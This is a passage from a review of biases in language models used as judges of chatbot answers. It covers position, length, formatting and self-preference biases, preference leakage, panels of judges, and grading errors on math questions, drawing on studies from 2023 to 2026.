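The excess was at most 6 points for the five models of 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). It was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges. All seven judged the same pairs, so easier questions cannot explain the improvement. However, the answers were not chosen to be close in quality, and two evenly matched chatbots might still produce more conflicts.

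Weaker and cheaper judges still need checking for position bias. In Norman and colleagues' audit of 21 judges, the small model Qwen 3 8B was highly repeatable but strongly favoured one position. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. A typical judge model of 2026 costs 37 times as much to run. All eight had position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points.

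Two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was hardly affected by the order when it wrote out its judgment. The extra training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation could explain the difference, but the experiment could not show which. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removed the position bias and doubled the cost. It changed the decision models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

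## Experiments on length, formatting and style

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer of two answers even when that answer is no better. A swap test cannot reveal it, so researchers have to change the answers, the scoring instructions or the way they calculate the win rate. The instructions are a natural place to start because LMSYS's general prompt listed "level of details" as a criterion.

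### Scoring the Vicuna questions without the detail criterion

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning*, scored answers to the Vicuna questions with and without this criterion. They had developed a method in which a language model answers a question by writing a Python program that prints the answer. These answers tended to be short. When GPT-4 wrote the programs, the printed answer was longer than GPT-4's ordinary answer on only 24% of the questions.

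GPT-4 then scored the two kinds of answer side by side. The team measured how far length went with winning:

length bias = 2 × |share of cases in which the longer answer won − 0.5|

A value of 0% means that the longer answer won half the time, and 100% means that it always won or always lost.

| Model that wrote the answers | Detail a criterion? | Score of program answers relative to ordinary ones | Length bias |
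|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4 | No | 105.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 101.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 102.5% | 10.3% |

For GPT-4's answers, the new prompt turned a deficit of seven points into a lead of five. That 12-point swing is larger than the 8-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT in LMSYS's test. The prompt made little difference for GPT-3.5's answers.

The missing criterion may not explain the whole change, because the new prompt also left out helpfulness and included the instruction "Do not bias on either longer or shorter answers." The formula does not show the direction of the bias, so a value of 26.7% could mean that the longer answer won 63% of the time or only 37%. The second is quite possible here, since the program answers, which were mostly shorter, now had the higher total.

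A judge that favors detailed answers is following instructions if its prompt asks for detail. To test for length bias, researchers need longer answers that are no better by the judge's own criteria.

### The repetitive-list test

Zheng and colleagues made padded answers from 23 MT-bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items in front of the original ones. A list of five tips became a list of ten, with every tip given twice. A judge failed the test if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

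GPT-4 failed on 2 of the 23 answers (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 (91.3%). GPT-4 was clearly the best of the three, but with so few answers its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%.

The test covers only crude padding. Every added item repeats one a few lines further down, so a judge can catch the padding by noticing the repetition, without judging whether the text is useful. Chatbots more often add length with an introduction, a general caveat or an eighth tip that is true but barely useful. These additions don't repeat anything, so GPT-4's result is only weak evidence of how it would treat them.

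### Wrong answers against short ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how judges weigh length against accuracy. They used 40 of the Vicuna questions, from the generic, knowledge, common sense and counterfactual categories. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, which the researchers checked and edited. Half the answers had about 100 words and half about 50. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner.

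Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major ones were false facts or bad advice. One answer about dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

Comparing every pair of versions in both orders took 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers judged the pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200. The instructions included the same four criteria as the Vicuna prompt. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, of which these are half:

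| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical errors, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
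| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

GPT-4 rated answers with about three minor errors 110 Elo points above correct answers half as long, which corresponds to winning about 65% of the time. It also rated answers with major factual errors above answers with bad grammar, whereas the experts strongly preferred the ungrammatical ones.

Part of this preference for longer answers is reasonable, since a 50-word answer usually contains less information and a reader might reasonably accept one wrong name to get twice as much advice. It is harder to defend GPT-4 for sometimes preferring an answer with major errors to the short correct one, even though it mentioned the errors in its explanation.

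Wu and Aji then had GPT-4 judge accuracy, helpfulness and language in three separate requests. On accuracy, the short correct answer rose to second place with 1158 points, behind the long correct answer (1200) and ahead of the one with several minor errors (993). Halving the length of a correct answer had lowered its score by 386 points in the overall verdict, but lowered it by only 42 points on accuracy. GPT-4 could therefore detect many of the errors, but gave them too little weight in a single overall verdict.

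### Predicting the win rate at equal length

An evaluator can also keep the judge unchanged and correct its verdicts afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a later benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. They estimated what a chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

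They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each question:

probability of winning = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. The formula has three parts:

- θ is the chatbot's general strength compared with the baseline.
- φ is how much length sways the verdict. The length difference on the question is d, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off, so going from twice to three times the length matters less than the first doubling.
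- γ is the difficulty of the question for the baseline, and ψ is how much the chatbot's chances depend on it.

Setting d to zero removes the middle term. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the remaining predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ × γ) over all questions

Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and a chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore question difficulty, the chatbot's chance of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 55%. If the two answers were the same length, it would be logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

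The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it.

It also changed the rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, rose 20 places, while Guanaco-13B fell 12. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), though a starting correlation of 0.94 left little room for improvement.

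A developer could exploit the correction by cutting every answer to a few characters, except those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. With GPT-4's answers, this trick raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps φ small, which reduced the rate to 12.2%.

### When added length is added value

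An objection to this correction is that longer answers are often better. If a chatbot wins some questions because it has more to say and so writes more, φ includes that advantage and the correction removes it, because the regression uses the length of an answer but no information about what the extra text contains.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an analysis that supports this objection. The analysis divides the win rate into a part that does not depend on length and a part that depends on how much information the answer contains, and it attributes the success of longer answers mainly to the added information. But it measures information by how unpredictable the text is, so an irrelevant fact can count as much as a useful one.

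Dubois and colleagues' experiment with concise and detailed answers is the best reply. Changing one sentence of instruction made a model's highest win rate nearly three times its lowest. The detailed answers may well have been somewhat better, but people read a leaderboard to compare models, and the model was the same throughout. Removing the effect of length also brought the results closer to Chatbot Arena's, which suggests that the judge had valued length more than human voters did. If voters had valued length as much as GPT-4 Turbo did, removing its effect should have made the match worse.

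The corrected rate is an estimate, and for some chatbots it is a poor one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model. If a chatbot always writes more than the baseline, the regression has to extrapolate to lengths that the chatbot never produced. AlpacaEval does not check for this. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length they requested.

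### Learning the style without the knowledge

Length is one part of a style that also includes confident wording, clear structure and a helpful tone. Vicuna learned this style from ChatGPT's conversations, so GPT-4 might score it highly partly because it sounds like ChatGPT.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tests this idea on imitation models, which are trained on another chatbot's output. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of imitation data, according to the later conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. Crowd workers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. GPT-4 also rated the best models' answers as competitive, according to a passage from the study quoted by The Decoder.

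On tests with known answers, however, the models improved on tasks that their imitation data covered but hardly at all on others. Models trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT's output were no better than before at answering factual questions, and some were worse. They wrote fluently and confidently but made more factual mistakes than ChatGPT. Neither the crowd workers nor GPT-4 had noticed enough of these mistakes to lower their ratings much.

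Zheng and colleagues' training experiments also separate style from knowledge. They trained several versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different amounts of conversation:

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Tuning data | MMLU | MT-bench score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca | 4.4 million tokens | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
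| Vicuna, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |

Training on 3,000 good conversations gave Vicuna 98% of the gain in GPT-4's score that it got from the full data, but only 18% of the gain on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Alpaca, trained on about as much text as this smaller set, did better on MMLU, but GPT-4 scored it 1.4 points lower. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of conversations can quickly teach "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)".

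The word "style" slightly understates what the model learned. A base model that rambles instead of answering is of little use, so learning to respond to the request is a real improvement. Training on the small set also raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 0.22 to 0.32, as much as training on the full data did. But a developer who looked only at GPT-4's scores would have concluded that the other 365 million tokens were unnecessary.

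### Whether people share the preference

People favour long answers too. In Wu and Aji's experiment, all four groups of judges tended to prefer the longer text, GPT-4 the most and the experts the least. However, GPT-4 also reacted more strongly to everything else, so it helps to compare the effect of length with the effect of errors. The table below shows the Elo points a correct 100-word answer lost when it was half as long, and when it contained several major errors.

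| Judge | Loss for half the length | Loss for major errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 133 | 270 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 621 | 0.6 |
| Claude-1 | 268 | 341 | 0.8 |
| Crowd workers | 121 | 66 | 1.8 |

By this measure GPT-4 was close to the experts, while the crowd workers differed from both. They penalized a short answer almost twice as heavily as one full of false claims, probably because few of them checked the facts. Asking them to judge accuracy separately barely helped, as they still rated a short answer with major errors at 955 and a short correct one at 963.

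AlpacaEval did not originally correct for length because people had shown similar biases in its data. Dubois and colleagues explain that this became a problem once developers could tune their chatbots to the leaderboard, since they could exploit the judge's preference for long answers further than people would probably have tolerated. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier research in which judge models favoured long answers more than people did.

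Because people share the preference, the judge's agreement with human verdicts is useful evidence that it can predict which answers users will like, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which answers are right.

### Why measurements from 2026 disagree

Three studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether judge models still favour length. Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a strong bias in three of five judges, and Lukassen and colleagues found that the newest judges punish padding. The studies measured different things:

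| Study | What the judges compared | Measure of bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Ordinary MT-bench answers | Correlation between length difference and verdict | Below 0.011 for all 21 judges |
| Soumik | An answer and a longer copy with no new facts | Share of verdicts for the longer version minus share for the shorter | From +0.44 to −0.12 |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Two answers, before and after padding one of them | Verdicts that change, beyond those that change on repetition | 2026 judges punish padding, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards it |

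The choice of judges does not explain why Norman and colleagues' results differ from Soumik's, because all five of Soumik's judges were among the 21 in the audit. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001 in the audit and a score of +0.44 in Soumik's test. The figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.003 and +0.40.

A correlation between length and score across ordinary answers can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. A judge that prefers long essays and short solutions to math problems could have a correlation of zero and still be swayed by length on every question. The values are also puzzlingly low. The stronger chatbots in MT-bench probably wrote longer answers, so even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation. Norman and colleagues warn against treating the problem as solved, because they used a single prompt and switched off the built-in reasoning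 of several judges.

Soumik's test is closer to the definition of verbosity bias. It used 50 pairs in which the longer version was about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts, so a fair judge should declare a tie. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer version, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less strongly (+0.24). GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly favoured the shorter one, though with only 50 pairs such small scores may be due to chance.

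As a check, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. They favored longer answers when the extra length added real content, but three of them also favored answers that were merely padded.

Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another. A judge biased against padding passes the first test easily, because it already favors the other answer. In the second test, all five judge models from 2026 showed this bias, despite a prompt to ignore length. Some of the changed verdicts may have been fair, since the better answer was better mainly for its clarity, which padding reduces. Either way, a correction that assumes judges favor length could make these models' verdicts worse.

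*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges for questions about images, defines length bias in a way that avoids some of these problems:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

A judge that is right 80% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% of the time when the shorter one is better has a bias of 20 percentage points towards length. This method works with ordinary answers and shows the direction of the bias, but someone has to establish first which answer is better.

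### Headings, bullets and bold type

Formatting affected the judges in Soumik's study more than length did. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3. Only GPT-4o was nearly neutral, at 0.10.

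Markdown can make a text easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four model judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come only from their personal taste. When the model judges were asked to reason step by step before the verdict, the preference fell but was still large, at 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging.

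## Judges that grade their own or related models

Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI made both ChatGPT and GPT-4, the judge. This connection could have raised Vicuna's scores, and neither swapping the order of the answers nor correcting for their length would reveal the effect.

A judge model can prefer its own or a relative's answers for three reasons that are easy to confuse:

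- The answers are better. A model that solves more problems than its rivals should win more comparisons, whoever judges them.
- The answers resemble the judge's own writing. If the judge then rates them higher than their quality warrants, this is self-preference.
- The developer trained the graded model on text from the judge, or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use their title's term for the inflated scores that can result.

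Training on a model's text is one way of coming to resemble it, so self-preference and preference leakage overlap.

### Early signs

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared win rates from model judges with win rates from people. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited and the differences too small to determine whether models favour their own answers. They also saw no easy way to run a controlled test, since rewriting an answer in another model's style may change its quality.

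Dettmers and colleagues found a larger gap on the Vicuna questions. GPT-4's Elo rating was 172 points higher when it was the judge than when people were. At these ratings, it would beat the runner-up, Guanaco-65B, 87% of the time by its own votes and 71% by human ones. Careless human votes would narrow the gaps between chatbots' ratings, but the other seven chatbots were spread over similar ranges, 143 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 114 with people. GPT-4's answers may also have been better in ways that crowd workers missed, such as factual accuracy.

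### Recognising and preferring its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether self-preference depends on self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from someone else's. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, in both orders and without being told who wrote which. In a separate request, it had to pick out its own summary.

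GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, and the results for pairs of models suggest that quality was not the only reason. If two judges applied the same standard, their average preferences for their own text would add up to 1. They added up to more, so on some articles both judges must have favoured their own summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both reached over 90% accuracy, and the better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred that text. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, followed the same linear trend.

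This suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognition causes preference. The training also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could have raised both measures. The experiment covered only news summaries, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for the quality of the summaries. Llama 2's results are especially weak evidence because it reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries swapped places.

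A judge may also favor text labeled as its own, even without recognizing it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then scored one another's choices. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. But choices labeled "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. The Vicuna prompt named the chatbots only "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", so such labels can't have affected its scores.

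### Holding the quality of the answers fixed

Questions with known answers make it possible to tell whether a judge's preference for its own answers is justified or harmful. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers to mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions against those of seven other models. They looked at the questions that only one of the two models being compared had answered correctly.

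When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer to a math question, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. It gave wrong answers less often than weaker models did, but when it gave one, it was more likely to choose it over a correct answer.

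That 86% looks like strong self-preference, but there is a simpler explanation. A model that makes a mistake when answering may make the same mistake when judging, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

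In both cases the judge compared the worse answer with the same better one. Some of the results were as follows:

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Self-preference after the subtraction | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62% | +19 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 65% | +23 points | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21% | −4 points | 50 |
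| GPT-4 | Summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49% | −18 points | 59 |
| GPT-4 | Summaries (XSum) | 47% | −23 points | 104 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. In the summarisation task that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own worse summary than another model's. That result is less certain than the ones for mathematics, because GPT-5, another OpenAI model, decided which summaries were worse. The method also can't guarantee that two wrong answers are equally persuasive, although Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only cases where both models made the same mistake.

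Reasoning before the verdict may reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But when Roytburg and colleagues prompted judges to reason step by step, this had an inconsistent effect on what remained after the subtraction, and self-preference seemed to increase in the Qwen models.

Current models still favour their own answers by another measure. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without names. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each answer, the researchers compared two ranks:

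rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. A small part of this gap arises because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down, by a seventh of that distance on average. If all eight models did this equally, each would be lifting its own answer by about 1.07 places. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by 0.09 places.

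The two studies seem to disagree because they hold different things fixed. Ansari and colleagues had different judges grade the same answer, so a model that repeats its own medical error when judging counts as biased. Roytburg and colleagues compared how the same judge graded answers by different authors, which removes the effect of shared errors. Their measure is better for testing whether a judge favours text because it wrote it. But the medical study's measure may matter more to someone reading a leaderboard, because a model gains from judging itself whether the cause is favouritism or a repeated error.

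### Relatives and students

Judges can also favour models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four, though no judge assessed its own answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the votes from Qwen judges and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The same calculation gives 3.4 to 8.4 points for the other families. Measuring how much more often Qwen judges chose Qwen's answers than other answers gives a bias of 16 points, but this is a less fair comparison because the gap is mostly due to Qwen's answers being good.

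Familiar wording may explain much of this. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, and the judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family as to other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect, because something else could make an answer more predictable and also lead the judge to favor it.

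Preference leakage involves a less direct relationship, and it is the closest to Vicuna's situation. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of a small base model on each set of answers. They then compared these "student" models, using the three "teachers" as judges. Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers. The last column below shows what the score would mean for two students that are equally good:

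| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score | Student's win rate under the related judge |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers (new prompts) | 22.3% | 61% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% |

These scores come from students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. There was almost no leakage between students of GPT-4o and students of Llama 3.3, so the effect is not universal. It was larger for subjective questions than for mathematics.

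The judges did not seem to recognise their students. GPT-4o identified its student's answer in a pair 52% of the time, which is close to chance. But a small program trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the students' answers carried traces of their teachers. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

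### What this means for Vicuna

GPT-4 was not one of the five chatbots in the original test, so it never graded itself. The other possibilities depend on Vicuna's opponent:

| Opponent | Were Vicuna's answers better? | Did they resemble OpenAI's writing more? | Did Vicuna learn more from OpenAI's models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Almost certainly, since LLaMA had no instruction tuning | Yes | Yes |
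| Alpaca | Probably, though length complicates the comparison | Probably | Yes, but Alpaca had also learned from one |
| Bard | Unclear | Probably | Probably |

LLaMA often failed to answer the question at all, so Vicuna hardly needed a favourable judge to beat it. Any advantage from GPT-4 favouring related models should partly cancel out against Alpaca, whose training data also came from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. But Vicuna and Alpaca were trained on very different amounts of OpenAI-written text, and Li and colleagues found that leakage rises with the share of training data that comes from the related model.

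Most of Vicuna's training conversations probably came from GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 was only about two weeks old when LMSYS released Vicuna. The closest row in the leakage table is therefore "same family, different series". An effect of that size would give one of two equally good chatbots about one extra win in 80 questions, which can't explain why Vicuna beat LLaMA and Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions. But that experiment used different models, and the effect on GPT-4 in 2023 could have been larger.

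Bard's total was only 8.5 points above Vicuna's, so even a small bias towards OpenAI's style could have hidden a larger lead for Bard. However, Vicuna was 75 Elo points ahead of Bard in the human votes that Dettmers and colleagues collected, and 72 points ahead in GPT-4's votes. If GPT-4 had strongly favoured Vicuna because of its training, the gap should have been larger in GPT-4's votes than in the human ones.

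This kind of bias is a less likely explanation for the "90% of ChatGPT's quality" figure. Vicuna got its style from ChatGPT, which is also more closely related to GPT-4, so a preference for OpenAI's writing should have helped ChatGPT at least as much as Vicuna.

Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that GPT-4 favours such students. On average, three Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher with AlpacaEval 2.0's GPT-4 judge than with Chatbot Arena's human voters. Li and colleagues also collected human-judged comparisons in which one answer came from a student such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. But a judge that favoured these answers for their layout or length would produce the same results, and neither test included an unrelated judge for comparison.

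GPT-4 also wrote the questions, which may suit the kind of answer OpenAI's models give, such as an orderly list of tips. Nobody seems to have measured this possible bias for the Vicuna benchmark.

A direct test would be fairly easy because LMSYS published the answers. Judges from several other companies could compare the same answers in both orders. Google's models would have to be excluded because they are related to Bard. If Vicuna did clearly better against Bard under GPT-4 than under the other judges, that would point to a bias from shared origins. Rewriting all the answers in one style would then show how much of the difference came from style. A researcher could isolate the effect of the training data by training LLaMA twice on the same requests, once with ChatGPT's answers and once with answers from another company's model.

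### Judges from other families, and panels of judges

Using a judge from another family is the simplest remedy, but that judge may be related to one of the other models being compared. Such relationships can also be hard to check because developers rarely disclose all their training data. In Soumik's comparison of Gemini's and Claude's answers, the judges did not consistently favor answers from their own families, so a shared developer is only a rough guide to bias.

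Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, averaged the scores of a panel of three small models from different makers: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. On 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, the panel's ranking of chatbots had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4 alone. The panel cost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second, while people ranked that version fourth.

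Each of the small models alone matched the human ranking slightly better than GPT-4 did, with values of 0.68 to 0.73, so not all of that improvement came from combining judges. Verga and colleagues did not test the panel on mathematics or reasoning.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias when models judged image captions. All 12 judges favoured their own captions, and some related models favoured each other's. A weighted combination of judges reduced the bias.

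Averaging the judges' scores reduces a bias but does not remove it. If one of three judges adds 0.6 points to a related model's answer and the other two add nothing, the average still rises by 0.2. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of the outcomes changed when they replaced a panel balanced across the four families with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the contestants.

The more serious objection is that different models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges a classification task with known labels and measured how strongly their errors went together. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and even the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.16. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth follows from the average:

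effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, calculated as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. These judges were classifying items; when models grade chatbots, shared tastes could matter as well as shared errors.

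A panel of judges best reduces the effect of preferences that differ between its members, such as each judge's preference for its own model family. It can't cancel a preference they all share, such as the preference for markdown that Soumik found in judges from three companies. If a panel without OpenAI models scored Vicuna lower than GPT-4 did, that would be evidence that GPT-4 favors Vicuna because of their shared origins. If the score stayed the same, the judges might share GPT-4's preference for ChatGPT's writing style.

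## Tests on questions with known right answers

Questions with known answers are a sharper test of a judge than human votes. GPT-4 is wrong if it accepts an incorrect sum, whereas either side may have the better case when it disagrees with a human about a travel blog post. Disagreement among raters also does not limit the judge's score on these questions.

Tests with known right answers also reveal errors that a judge and a human rater share. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers assessing a difficult proof or program in a few minutes may choose the longer or more plausible answer. They say a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then consider its style. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the wrong answer "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but ignores the question.

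LMSYS noted from the start, in its blog post, that GPT-4 is "not very good at judging coding/math tasks", but gave no figures.

### Ten math questions and a bookshop

In the follow-up study, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten math questions. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 cases, and failed a case if it called a wrong answer correct.

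| How GPT-4 graded | Failures |
|---|---|
| With the default prompt | 14 of 20 |
| After solving the problem itself in the same reply | 6 of 20 |
| With its own solution, written separately, as a reference | 3 of 20 |

With only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 failures could easily be due to chance, though the drop from 14 to 3 is less likely to be.

One of the study's examples asks for the total cost of five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45:

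5 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 2 × 45 = 100 + 90 + 90 = 280

One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 calculated the three subtotals correctly, but then wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 was 295 and called the $295 answer accurate. Given the same question without the chatbots' answers, it answered $280. Its choice of winner was reasonable, because 295 is much closer to 280 than 115 is, so a test that recorded only the winner would not have revealed the mistake.

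The likely cause is that every token GPT-4 writes depends on the text before it, and the judging prompt already contained "$295" as an answer to the question. That makes GPT-4 more likely to write 295 as its own total. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the three failure rates. Solving the problem first helps only partly, because the chatbots' answers are still in the prompt, and GPT-4 often repeated the same mistake in its own solution. The chatbots' answers can't influence a solution written in a separate request.

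GPT-4 made the same kind of error on a logic question. Two chatbots were told that oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas, and both denied that bananas cost more than the other two fruits. GPT-4 accepted both answers, although it solved the problem when given the question by itself.

The three math questions in the Vicuna benchmark correspond to the middle row of the table, because their prompt also asked GPT-4 to solve the problem first.

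A separate solution can itself be wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the 40 math and reasoning questions in MT-bench. Fifteen were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

### JudgeBench: one right answer, one wrong

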